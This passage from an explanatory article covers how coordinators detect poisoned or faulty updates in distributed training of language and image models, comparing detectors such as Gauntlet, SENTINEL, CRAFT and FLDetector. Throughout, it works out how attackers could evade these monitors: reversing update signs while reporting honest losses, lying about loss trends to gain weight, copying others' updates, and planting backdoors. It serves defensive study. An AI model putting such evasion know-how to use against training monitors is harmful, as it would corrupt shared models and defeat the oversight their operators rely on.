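| D, copied from B | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.33 | +1.15 |

Length doesn't help the coordinator here. If C sent an update ten times as large, its length would stand out but its cosine would stay the same, so a monitor needs to measure both. C also lowers the honest participants' cosines, which would be 0.96 if only A and B took part. D scores as well as B on every measure. The coordinator might notice that their updates are identical, but D could prevent this by adding a little noise to its update.

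Cosine similarity also relies on most participants being honest. If A trained alongside three attackers who all sent C's update, A's average cosine would be −1 and each attacker's would be 0.33, so A would look like the attacker. The loss test would still give A +1.15 and each attacker −1.65, because it tests each update on the coordinator's data instead of comparing it with the other updates. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) ranks updates by their loss on the coordinator's data, so it requires only one honest participant per round.

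That approach needs data the coordinator can trust. *FedGreed* (2025) requires a trusted approximation of the true loss, such as one computed from a representative sample of the task. It also notes that the participants' larger datasets may approximate the true loss much better, which is why the coordinator wants their help. The coordinator is therefore likely to know least about the cases where participants could improve the model most. For example, if all its test scans come from adults, an honest update from a children's hospital may score close to zero.

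### Trends in reported loss

A coordinator with no trusted data may have to rely on what participants report. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, propose a detector that uses nothing but the training loss ℓ that each participant reports. For participant k in round t, it computes the relative change since the previous round:

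rₖ(t) = |ℓₖ(t) − ℓₖ(t−1)| / ℓₖ(t−1)

A large change in a participant's reported loss triggers a flag for possible poisoning. A very small change while the loss is still high also triggers a flag, since a free-rider may report nearly the same loss every time. The coordinator then reduces the participant's weight for a fixed number of rounds and restores it if no new flag appears.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the detector with five participants, one of them malicious, who trained a model on handwritten digits for 20 rounds. Final accuracy was 84 per cent with the detector and 41 per cent without it. This result is hard to interpret, because the attacker falsified its reported loss, which standard federated averaging doesn't use. A false report alone should therefore not have harmed the model, and the paper describes no tampering with the update that would explain the drop to 41 per cent.

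Now suppose that C trains honestly and reports its true loss, 0.42 in one round and 0.38 in the next, but makes its update harmful by reversing the sign before sending it. The relative change in loss is 0.04 / 0.42, or about 10 per cent, which is unremarkable. The detector never examines the update, so C keeps its full weight.

If the attack works, the loss eventually rises for every participant, because they all start each round from the same damaged model. Suppose all five report a jump in loss from 0.40 to 0.90, and the detector flags them all and cuts their weights from 1 to 0.1. The coordinator divides by the sum of the weights, so the equal cuts cancel out and participant C keeps its 20 per cent share of the average.

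C could increase its share further by starting to lie at that point. If it reports a smooth decline while the four honest participants report the jump, only C keeps a weight of 1, and its share rises to 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.1) = 71 per cent. These figures are calculated from the detector's formulas and are not experimental results. Such a detector therefore seems useful for finding broken machines, whose owners have no reason to lie, but not as the only defence against an attacker.

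Reported loss is safer to use alongside a measurement of the update. In an experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), 40 per cent of 200 participants sent roughly the reverse of their honest updates. To appear useful, they also reported losses between the honest average and one standard deviation below it. The coordinator adjusted each participant's weight during training, using both the reported loss and the direction of the update. Mild under-reporting helped the attackers for a time, but their updates kept pointing the wrong way, and their weights eventually fell to zero.

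### Compression as a signal

Participants often compress their updates to save bandwidth, and many compression programs discard some detail. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, use the lost detail to look for attackers. Honest updates come from similar training, and compression tends to affect them in similar ways. It may have a different effect on an update constructed by an attack program, even if that update's length and direction look normal.

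In their system, CRAFT, the coordinator compresses every update again, because an attacker could lie about how its own compression went. CRAFT records five values for each update:

- the size of the compression error relative to the update's length
- the cosine similarity between the update before and after compression
- the average squared error per parameter
- the change in the share of values close to zero
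- the compression ratio, meaning how much smaller the file became

It then finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the participants and assigns each participant a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

weight = 1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

where d = 1 at the edge of the cluster. A participant halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.5, and one at the edge gets only 0.06. Finally, CRAFT takes a weighted median of the updates.

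Shome and Eiers simulated 25 participants, 9 of them malicious, on three datasets with six kinds of attack. CRAFT had the highest final accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others. In one attack on a ten-class image classifier, the attackers sent enlarged updates in the opposite direction to the honest ones. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent with plain averaging, no better than guessing, while CRAFT reached 54.1 per cent.

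DnC, an older method that removes updates that deviate in suspicious directions, did best in 8 of the 18 combinations and was never more than 3.7 points behind, so CRAFT isn't clearly more accurate. CRAFT's practical advantage is that, unlike DnC, it doesn't require a rough estimate of the number of attackers, which a real coordinator usually doesn't have. CRAFT increased the coordinator's processing time on the image classifier from 0.40 to 1.35 seconds per round, and took a little over 3 seconds on the other two datasets.

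CRAFT needs an honest majority whose data are similar. With 16 honest participants out of 25, a cluster of about 13 leaves out a few honest participants, who then have almost no influence. When Shome and Eiers gave participants increasingly different data, the gap between honest and malicious updates narrowed from about 7.0 to 4.0 under one attack, but the attackers' combined weight stayed below 1.3 per cent. The study did not cover backdoors.

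The signal also depends on the type of compression. CRAFT's compressor predicts values and rounds the differences, which affects an update's fine structure in several ways. Keeping only the largest values, as participants in Covenant-72B did, gave a weaker signal in the same study. On the most informative of the five values, the gap between honest and malicious updates was about 3.7 with that method and 21.5 with CRAFT's compressor.

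### Scores for machines in a pipeline

A machine in a pipeline passes on activations instead of an update, so a monitor needs something else to compare them with. Dolatabadi and colleagues keep a running average for each stage:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · hₜ

where hₜ is the average output of all machines at that stage and β sets how slowly the running average changes. With β = 0.9, the newest output counts for 10 per cent. Trusted nodes between the stages compare each machine's output with the running average from the step before.

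The nodes use four measures of distance between the values a machine returns and the running average. The simplest is the share of values whose sign has flipped. If the running average is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4) and a machine returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1), two of the four signs differ and the score is 0.5. The nodes compare gradients in the same way. The operators need a warm-up period with only honest machines to establish the first averages.

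In tests with up to 176 machines, the system's F1 score exceeded 90 per cent. F1 combines the share of attackers that a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct. The system missed weak attacks more often than strong ones, but Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the missed attacks do little damage because they barely raise the loss. This argument applies to sabotage but not to backdoors, which may do damage while barely raising the loss.

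The final loss can also help to score machines in a pipeline. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) propose CLASP in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*. CLASP samples the routes that data take through the machines and uses the losses to estimate each machine's contribution. If routes through machine 3 end with an average loss of 2.9 and routes that avoid it end with 2.6, machine 3 is worth investigating.

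### How Gauntlet works

Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, combines all three kinds of measurement. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, used for a smaller model on the same blockchain. A validator, a machine with access to the current model and every update, scores the participants. The scores determine who gets paid and whose updates enter the average.

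The most important measurement is a loss score on a random sample of training data:

sₖ = L(θ) − L(θ + β · sign(Δₖ))

The sign function replaces every positive value with +1 and every negative value with −1. Scoring uses it because the system also took the sign of the combined update before applying it. The step size β is smaller than in training because one participant's update is noisier than an average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that large steps often produced negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

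Even so, the same participant doing the same work could get very different scores in neighbouring rounds. Suppose A scores 0.020 and B scores 0.010 in round 100, and they score 0.004 and 0.002 in round 101. B's score in round 100 is higher than A's in round 101, although A did better both times. Gauntlet therefore ranks participants tested in the same round and feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. A participant's rating rises when it beats others and falls when it loses to them. This also works when the validator tests only a few participants at a time, much as chess players can be rated without all playing each other.

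A good rating doesn't prove that a participant did its own work. Updates are visible to everyone, so D can copy B's and get B's loss score. One person can also register several times and submit the same update under each name. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of the data in every round and compares the improvement on that portion with the improvement on random data:

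μ(new) = γ · μ(old) + (1 − γ) · sign(s(assigned) − s(random))

where γ sets how much of the old value remains. An honest participant's update should usually help more on the data it trained on. If it does so in 80 per cent of rounds, μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. D's copied update has no special connection with D's portion, so it wins about half the time and μ stays near zero. The validator needs many rounds to tell the two apart: with γ = 0.9, chance alone would typically push D's value about 0.23 above or below zero. A participant that trains on its assigned data and then adds something harmful can pass this test.

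Other checks are cheap enough to run on many more participants. The validator checks that each update arrives within a short time window and has the right format. It also checks whether a participant is working from the current model. Each participant sends two values from every tensor, or block of parameters, and the validator compares them with its own copy:

synchronisation score = (1 / αN) · Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(participant)|

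where N is the number of values and α is the learning rate. Every parameter moves by α in each round, so the score estimates how many rounds the participant has fallen behind. If α is 0.001 and the values differ by 0.004 on average, the score is 4, which is over the limit of 3.

The estimate can be too low because a parameter that moves up and then down returns to where it started. If the directions were random, a participant ten rounds behind would score only about 2.5 and pass. The participant reports these values itself, but the validator knows what they should be, so they are hard to fake without the current model.

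A participant that fails any of these checks has its μ multiplied by 0.75. Three failures in a row reduce μ to 42 per cent of its original value, and five reduce it to 24 per cent. But the penalty only works when μ is positive. Multiplying a μ of −0.4 by 0.75 gives −0.3, which is slightly better for the participant.

The overall score is μ multiplied by the OpenSkill rating, so a participant needs both useful updates and evidence of its own work. To set payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from every score and squares the results. With scores of 11, 3 and 1, the squares are 100, 4 and 0, and the best participant receives 96 per cent of the money. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that someone with ten processors would earn more by running one strong participant than ten weak ones.

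### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, with no control over who joined. The validator tested and ranked 5 participants per round, and the system averaged the updates of the 15 with the highest overall scores. The model performed about as well as one the team trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and their scores on two other tests were within half a point of each other. The comparison isn't exact, because participants could process more data than the standard 400,000 tokens per round and had a financial reason to do so.

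The team also simulated three participants: one that did the standard amount of work, one that processed twice as much data, and one that paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The ratings soon separated them in the expected order. This shows that Gauntlet can tell good work from careless work, but none of the three sent a deliberately harmful update, so the simulation did not measure how often Gauntlet catches an attacker.

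Lidin and colleagues concede that some malicious participants may behave in ways the scoring doesn't detect, and that a single bad update can do damage before the system lowers its sender's score. Testing only 5 participants per round lengthens this delay. With 25 participants, each would wait five rounds on average between loss tests, and one with a good rating could send several harmful updates in the meantime. The validator ran the fast checks on the top 15 more often, but those checks don't measure harm.

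The simplest way to exploit the delay is to send a very large update. The loss test uses only the signs of an update's values, so multiplying the whole update by 1,000 does not change its score, although the team had expected badly scaled updates to score poorly. A separate step protected the run by scaling all 15 updates to the same length before averaging them, which gave them equal weight. The team reported that this greatly reduced the effect of faulty and malicious participants.

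### Gauntlet in Covenant-72B

For the 72-billion-parameter model, Lidin and colleagues kept the loss test, the ratings and the comparison between assigned and random data. They extended the fast checks to all participants and raised the maximum number of updates in the average from 15 to 20. They also scaled the updates relative to their median length and stopped reducing the combined update to signs, a change that means a synchronisation score would no longer count rounds as simply.

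Participants trained for 30 steps (about 11.8 million tokens) between reports, and a round took about 21 minutes. Each update represented much more work than in the smaller run, so wrongly excluding an honest participant wasted far more computing time.

Participants' portions of the data could now overlap, which may make copying harder to detect. If D copies B's update, and a quarter of D's assigned data is also assigned to B, the update will help somewhat more on D's portion than on random data, so D's μ can rise above zero even though D did no training.

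The system left out about 31 per cent of active participants in an average round. The limit of 20 updates can't fully explain this, because the average round used only 16.9, so the checks must have excluded some participants even when places were free. Lidin and colleagues list failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying as reasons, but don't give a count for each. The 31 per cent may include slow or faulty machines as well as dishonest ones, so it isn't a detection rate. The model's good test results suggest that no harmful update badly damaged its general ability, but they don't rule out a backdoor.

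Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 in a dispute over who controls the network, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported. The part of the network that had hosted Gauntlet switched to a competition between complete models, such as dendriteholdings' language model *Teutonic-I 10B*. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, validators test each challenger on 10,000 samples, and the model with the lowest loss receives all the rewards until another beats it. The competition doesn't average updates from strangers, so a saboteur can't spoil the result by sending a bad one. But the winning participant supplies every parameter of the model and could include a backdoor.

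## Deciding that a measurement is anomalous

A score becomes an alarm only by comparison. If participant C's update has a length of 1.20, the monitor can't tell whether that is too long unless it knows how long updates normally are. The record of normal values is the baseline, and an anomaly is a measurement outside the range that the baseline allows. Many detectors use some version of this rule:

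|x − c| / s > τ

where x is the measurement, c is the centre of the baseline, s is its normal spread and τ is the limit. Suppose the other participants' updates are typically 0.50 long, with a spread of 0.10. C's update is then (1.20 − 0.50) / 0.10 = 7 spreads from the centre, which is over any sensible limit. But if C always trains for longer than the others and has sent updates of about 1.20 in every round, its latest one is normal compared with its own past. Whether an update is anomalous therefore depends on the baseline as much as on the update.

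### Anomaly, malice and harm

An anomaly does not prove malice, and neither of them proves harm. Each can occur without the other two.

Suppose a children's hospital joins a group of hospitals that treat adults. Its updates may be anomalous, pointing in an unusual direction because its patients are different, even though the hospital trains honestly and the model gets no worse.

A detector can miss malicious participants when their attack does almost no harm. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, tested backdoors activated by a white square in the corner of an image. When the square measured only 2 by 2 pixels, the backdoor worked on 0.1 per cent of the images, and the study's detector missed every participant who had tried to plant it.

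Harm can occur without malice or an anomalous measurement. If ten hospitals train a model together using the same labelling software, and a bug in that software marks one kind of tumour as harmless, the model learns to overlook the tumour. A monitor that compares the hospitals with one another detects nothing wrong, because all ten send similar updates.

Detectors measure anomalies but can't measure intent, and harm may not appear until someone uses the model. Papers on detection nevertheless tend to call every participant above the threshold malicious, which hides the possibility of a fault. *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, 2022) describes a detector that uses participants' gradient histories to identify malicious participants separately from unreliable ones. It reportedly tolerates up to 47.5 per cent malicious and 10 per cent unreliable participants. The distinction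 is useful because an operator would want to remove an attacker but help a hospital whose machine is broken.

### Four baselines

A monitor can take its normal values from four sources. Each requires an assumption about who is honest or whose data are typical, and with each the monitor can falsely flag a different kind of honest participant.

| Baseline | Assumption | Honest participant at risk of a false alarm |
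|---|---|---|
| The other participants in this round | Most are honest and have similar data | A hospital with unusual patients |
| The participant's own past | It was honest before, and honest updates change predictably | A hospital that has just bought a new scanner |
| A learned profile of honest updates | Nobody attacked while the monitor was learning | A hospital that joined later |
| A reference that the coordinator computes | The coordinator's data represent everyone's | A hospital whose patients are missing from those data |

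Comparing participants with one another requires no history or extra data. A common method is k-means clustering, which sorts updates into a fixed number of groups. The coordinator sets that number to two and treats the larger group as honest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that this discards honest updates when nobody is attacking. For example, if five honest updates have lengths of 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.60, k-means puts the last one in its own group and the coordinator discards it.

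Other clustering methods avoid the forced split by looking for dense groups without fixing their number in advance. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, honest updates may be so scattered that they look like outliers, while attackers who send nearly identical updates form a dense group that looks trustworthy. Attackers may also behave honestly in some rounds, so a limit that assumes 20 per cent of participants are attackers can be too strict in one round and too lenient in the next.

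#### The participant's own past

A hospital with unusual patients may still be consistent from round to round. *FLDetector* (2022) uses this by predicting each participant's next update from earlier rounds:

predicted Δₖ(t) = Δₖ(t−1) + H · (θ(t) − θ(t−1))

where H estimates how updates change as the parameters move. Suppose A's last update was +0.20, the parameter has since moved by +0.10, and H is −0.5. The prediction is 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15. If A sends +0.16, the mismatch is only 0.01, but if it sends −1.20 the mismatch is 1.35. The coordinator averages each participant's mismatch over 10 rounds, clusters the averages, and treats the participants with the larger ones as malicious.

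The paper presents the method as a defence against large numbers of attackers, which robust aggregation can't withstand in practice. Jia and colleagues later tested it with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, and got poor results in most cases. They blame the differences between participants' data, which make honest and malicious updates hard to tell apart. Some of their results are below, for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

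| Dataset | Attack | Honest participants flagged | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Training on images with a hidden trigger | 4% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Training on images with a hidden trigger | 54% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Training on mislabelled, untypical images | 80% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adjusting updates to resemble honest ones | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the detector misclassified every participant. Since it flags participants whose updates it predicts least accurately, the attackers' updates must have been more predictable than the honest participants'. An operator who acted on the result would have removed all 80 honest participants and continued training with the 20 attackers.

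Jia and colleagues argue that such a detector fundamentally cannot find participants who poison their data but then follow the training procedure, because these participants' updates are consistent. The good MNIST result doesn't quite fit this argument, since the attackers there also trained on poisoned images. A detector that works on one dataset and fails on another is hard to rely on, because operators of real systems don't know in advance which case applies.

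The method also requires participants to return for later rounds, which rules out most phones. If a participant was malicious from its first round, its history can't serve as a baseline for honest work.

#### A learned profile

A monitor can instead learn what honest updates look like during a period when it expects no attacks. Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, do this in four steps:

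1. In each of the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the coordinator takes the gradients for the model's last layer and measures how similar in direction the participants' gradients are.
2. It splits the participants into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one.
3. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarity scores in that cluster, and averages them over these rounds.
4. In later rounds, it accepts a participant only if |simₖ − μ| / σ is no greater than a fixed limit, where simₖ is the participant's similarity score.

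With μ = 0.60, σ = 0.10 and a limit of 2, the coordinator accepts scores from 0.40 to 0.80. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, about 5 per cent fall outside this range by chance. The real share is probably higher because the profile covers only the larger cluster. All participants are supposed to be honest during the learning period, but the profile leaves some of them out, so the system is likely to reject them later. The paper describes the rejected updates as malicious or low-quality without distinguishing between the two.

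Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested the system with 50 participants, of whom 5 to 25 per cent were attackers who changed the labels of one class of training examples. On a dataset of network traffic, with 25 per cent attackers and five learning rounds, the model recognised 77 per cent of examples in the targeted class. With each of four older defences, it recognised fewer than 1 per cent. On pictures of clothing, it recognised 92 per cent with the system and 81 to 89 per cent with the older defences. The system clearly protected these models, but the results don't include how many honest participants it rejected.

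#### A trusted reference

The coordinator can train on a small set of clean data to produce its own reference update. FLTrust, an older method, accepts participants whose updates point within 90 degrees of this reference (positive cosine similarity). This works even if most participants are malicious, but only if the clean data resemble the participants' data. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider this requirement unrealistic in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, because a coordinator can't know the distribution of data it never sees.

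Several designs try to do without such data. In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) built a reference model from a public dataset and used an auditor model to detect malicious updates. They tested this on heart recordings and data about people's movements. A public dataset may not exist for rarer tasks. Zhang and colleagues use a few participants (at least two) that the coordinator knows to be honest. That seems feasible among hospitals with contracts, but much less so among strangers.

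Dou and colleagues have the coordinator generate its own data. During the first rounds, it clusters the participants' models, averages only the largest cluster, and saves the resulting sequence of shared models. It then constructs artificial examples that would train a model along a similar path. Malicious models tend to have a higher loss on these examples than honest ones. Because the saved sequence comes from the largest cluster, the method still depends on an honest majority in the early rounds.

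Even a good reference doesn't determine where to set the limit. One version of this method accepts only participants whose loss is below the group's median. At most half of any group can be below its median, so with 100 honest participants and no attackers, the rule would flag at least 50. A second version avoids this guaranteed error by clustering the losses instead.

### How SENTINEL detects tampering in a pipeline

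SENTINEL, which Pluralis proposed for models split into stages, combines two of these baselines. Its running average starts as a profile from an honest warm-up and then follows the recent output of all machines at the same stage. Trusted nodes called verifiers compare each machine with this average.

The verifiers use four distance measures. In the earlier example, the running average was (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4) and a machine returned (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1).

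| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | The average gap between matching values | 0.30 |
| Normalised Euclidean distance | The pattern of values after removing differences in level and scale | 1.85 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | The overall distribution of values (here simplified to a comparison in sorted order) | 0.10 |
| Sign flips | The share of values with the opposite sign | 0.50 |

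A machine can easily evade a single measure. If it multiplies an honest output by ten, the signs and the normalised pattern stay the same, but the mean absolute difference rises sharply. If it shuffles the values, the sorted values stay the same, but the other measures usually change. The verifier flags a machine that exceeds the limit on any measure.

#### Setting the limit

The verifier sets each limit from the distances it accepted over the previous 100 steps. It sorts them and finds the median q₂ and the quartiles q₁ and q₃, which enclose the middle half of the values. It flags a machine with distance Γ if

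|Γ − q₂| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁)

with k = 1.5 at first. Suppose the mean absolute difference has a median of 0.20 and quartiles of 0.18 and 0.22. The quartiles are 0.04 apart, so the limit is 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06 on either side of the median. The verifier accepts distances between 0.14 and 0.26 and flags the machine in the example, whose distance is 0.30.

A distance below 0.14 also triggers a flag. This helps catch free-riders, because a machine that returned the running average would have a distance of zero, while honest results vary with every batch of text.

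For normally distributed distances, a k of 1.5 would flag about 4 per cent of honest results. The verifier therefore adjusts k until the share of recent values outside the limits is close to a target, such as just under 1 per cent. Here k would rise to about 1.9 and the accepted range would widen to roughly 0.12 to 0.28, which would still exclude the distance of 0.30. Because the recent values include only those that earlier limits accepted, the verifier may underestimate how often it flags honest machines.

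#### From a flag to a ban

The verifier immediately bans a machine whose distance is 100 times over the limit. A smaller violation adds one to the machine's violation counter, and the verifier bans the machine when the counter reaches five. After 100 consecutive clean steps, the counter goes down by one.

A fairly small difference in how often an honest machine exceeds a limit can determine whether it stays in the training run. If it exceeds a limit once every 150 steps, its violation counter returns to zero before each new violation, so it can continue indefinitely. If it exceeds a limit once every 90 steps, it never completes the 100 clean steps needed to reset the counter, and the fifth violation removes it after about 450 steps.

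The verifiers also have to avoid flagging machines for errors passed on from other machines. When a verifier flags a machine's activations, it signals the verifiers at later stages to mark that batch as tainted. They then stop counting violations for the batch and leave it out of their averages. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with their stored running average so that training can continue. If the tampering begins with a gradient, the verifiers do the same for the stages that the gradient would reach next. The machines receive no sign of these changes, which also keeps an attacker from learning that the tampering was detected.

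If more than half of the machines at a stage exceed the limits in the same step, the verifier treats this as a change in training itself and clears the flags. The next section covers how to tell such changes apart from attacks.

#### Test results

In their main tests, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines, arranged in 16 stages of eight. Two of the eight machines at a typical stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the attackers acted at a time. Training lasted 5,000 steps, and the first 1,000 were the honest warm-up.

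The team tested 12 kinds of tampering with activations. In nine of them, SENTINEL identified every attacker without a false ban, usually within seven steps. In the other three, it reached F1 scores of 88 to 94 per cent. When attackers returned only zeros, the model's final loss was 3.81 with SENTINEL, almost the same as in a run without attacks, and 11.76 without SENTINEL. The system missed several attacks on gradients. A later section covers these and the paper's theorem about undetected tampering.

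In a harder test, three of the eight machines at a stage were malicious, and each used a randomly chosen attack method. F1 scores were between 87 and 90 per cent on three collections of text. For one collection, the percentages are consistent with catching 36 of 39 attackers and wrongly flagging 7 honest machines.

SENTINEL depends heavily on its running average. When the verifiers used a single step's average instead, against attackers who returned outdated activations, precision (the share of flagged machines that are malicious) fell to 23 per cent. The system therefore flagged about ten honest machines for every three attackers. The final loss rose from 3.83 to 6.25.

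Using fewer distance measures also lowered precision, even though each additional measure can raise more false alarms. Precision was 43 per cent with sign flips alone and 84 per cent with all four measures. A likely reason is that attackers missed by a single measure keep sending bad values to later stages, making honest machines there look suspicious.

The limits didn't transfer equally well to other models. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the system caught all the attackers, but its precision against outdated activations was only 37.5 per cent. On the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters and used 176 machines, the F1 score was 80 per cent. The paper's figure of over 90 per cent therefore doesn't apply to all of its tests.

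#### What SENTINEL assumes

Every signal must pass through a trusted verifier, which is hard to arrange when participants' machines connect directly, as in Pluralis-13B. Trusted parties must also run the first and last stages.

Participants must also be honest during the warm-up. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the organisers first run one complete copy of the model on their own machines and then admit the public. This is practical if the organisers can afford a copy of every stage. Starting the checks too early produced many false alarms, because the signals change quickly early in training. Precision settled after about 1,000 steps.

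Finally, honest machines must outnumber malicious ones at each stage. A low proportion of attackers overall doesn't guarantee this. In the main tests, the team fixed the number of attackers per stage, but if 32 attackers among 128 machines joined stages at random, they would have a more than 80 per cent chance of making up at least half of some stage.

Dolatabadi and colleagues derive a safe number of attackers for random assignment. With b attackers in total, p stages and d machines per stage, every stage has an honest majority with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

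b ≤ dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

For 16 stages of eight machines and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, so it guarantees nothing. With 100 machines per stage, the formula allows 528 attackers among 1,600 machines, or about a third. The assumption is therefore much safer in large runs than in runs the size of Pluralis-8B, which had about 60 outside machines at a time.

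### How many alarms are false

When attackers are rare, even a detector with low error rates can flag more honest participants than attackers. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attackers and flags 1 per cent of honest participants. If 10 out of 1,000 participants are malicious, it flags 9.5 attackers and 9.9 honest participants on average.

The general formula is

precision = p · r / (p · r + (1 − p) · f)

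where p is the proportion of participants who are malicious, r is the recall (the share of attackers that the detector catches) and f is the false positive rate. Here precision is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099) = 49 per cent. The same detector looks much better or worse as the number of attackers changes:

| Attackers among 1,000 participants | Attackers flagged | Honest participants flagged | Share of flagged participants who are honest |
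|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 237.5 | 7.5 | 3% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |

Published tests usually resemble the first row. Jia and colleagues made 20 per cent of participants malicious by default, and Dolatabadi and colleagues used 25 to 37.5 per cent. These proportions are useful for testing a system under heavy attack, but they make precision look higher than it would be in a run with few attackers. If 1 per cent of participants were malicious, the detector in the example would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent to keep honest participants below a tenth of those it flags. An experiment with 80 honest participants in a single round can't measure a rate that low, because one error is a rate of 1.25 per cent.

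False alarms also accumulate over time. With a 1 per cent false positive rate per round and independent errors, an honest participant has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of going 100 rounds without a flag. A rule that bans participants at the first flag would therefore remove about 63 per cent of the honest ones within 100 rounds.

Requiring several flags greatly reduces false positives if the errors are independent. Only about 8 per cent of honest participants would receive three or more flags in 100 rounds, and 0.3 per cent would receive five or more. Attackers who misbehave in every round would reach five quickly. Counters such as SENTINEL's are based on this reasoning.

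However, errors are often not independent. A hospital with unusual patients has them in every round, so its updates may repeatedly fall outside the limits. If this happens in half of all rounds, the hospital reaches five flags in about ten rounds. Repeated flags are good evidence that a participant differs persistently from the baseline, but they don't show whether the cause is its data or its intentions.

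Systems that combine evidence over time have the same difficulty. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, uses a trust score that changes in every round:

trust(new) = trust(old) × (1 − λA + ηC)

where A measures how suspicious the update looks, C measures its usefulness, and λ and η set how strongly each counts. If λ is 0.5, an honest participant with a moderate A of 0.4 and no credit for usefulness keeps 80 per cent of its trust each round. After five rounds it has only 33 per cent left.

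In Palit's experiment, with ten participants and 20 per cent of them malicious, the scores barely separated attackers from honest participants, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.53. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest participant, so 0.5 is chance. Accumulating evidence over many rounds can reduce random errors, but it can't separate the two groups unless their underlying measurements differ.

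### Honest participants with rare data

Participants with data that the others lack are the most likely to trigger repeated false alarms, and they may also be the most valuable. If nine hospitals treat adults and one treats children, losing the children's hospital can have little effect on average accuracy, but the model may then perform badly on children.

The exclusion can reinforce itself. Without updates from the children's hospital, the model's loss on children's scans stays high while its loss on adults' scans falls. In the next round, the hospital's training has more error to correct than anyone else's, so its update is likely to be larger and to point in a more unusual direction. A detector that compares it with the other nine is then even more likely to flag it. Average accuracy can keep rising, so an operator who watches only that figure has no reason to suspect a problem.

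Jia and colleagues encountered a version of this problem while tracing backdoors after training. Their method starts from an image that the finished model misclassifies, and estimates how much each participant contributed to the error:

sₖ = − Σ αₜ · ∇ℓ(θₜ) · Δₖ(t)

Here ℓ is the model's loss when the wrong label counts as correct, ∇ℓ is its gradient, and αₜ is the learning rate. The sum runs over the rounds whose updates the coordinator saved. A high score means the participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

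If the wrong label is "bird", for example, an honest participant with many photographs of birds also pushes the model towards answering "bird" and so gets a high score. With this measurement alone, the method found all 20 attackers in a test on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged 10 of the 80 honest participants.

The team then repeated the calculation with a random image labelled "bird". A participant with many bird images scores high on both images, while an attacker scores high mainly on the image with the trigger. Using both scores, the method still found all 20 attackers and flagged no honest participants. Adding the second score worked because it directly tested the innocent explanation, that a participant had many bird images, instead of requiring a more extreme first score. This kind of tracing begins only after someone finds a misclassified image, and it requires stored updates, which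 took up about 15 gigabytes for 100 participants over 150 rounds.

During training, Zhang and colleagues try to recover unusual honest updates by clustering twice. The coordinator keeps the updates that the first clustering leaves isolated, generates artificial points along the edge of the cluster that contains the known honest participants, and clusters everything again. An isolated update close to that edge can now join the cluster, while a distant one remains outside.

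The cutoff for being close enough depends on the distance between two of the known honest participants. If both are large hospitals for adults, that distance is a poor guide to how far a children's hospital may reasonably be from them. Choosing trusted participants with different kinds of data would give the coordinator a more realistic idea of how much honest participants differ, but it would also let an attacker deviate further without being flagged.

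An operator can also choose a milder response than a ban. With 100 hospitals and a 1 per cent false positive rate, there would be about one false alarm per round, so staff could call the flagged hospital to ask whether its patients or equipment had changed. If the hospital showed that it treats children, for example, the operator could compare its future updates with its own past updates. This would not work for phones. At the same false positive rate, a run of 3,000 rounds with 300 phones in each would produce about 9,000 false alarms, and the coordinator would have no way to contact most of the owners.

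## Reading a dashboard: attack, drift or fault

When a detector flags a hospital, the operator has to find the cause before deciding what to do. They would want to block an attacker, repair a broken machine, and keep an honest hospital whose data have changed, but all three can produce the same measurements. The operator usually starts with a dashboard, a screen of charts and warnings drawn from the logged events.

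### Panels and alarms

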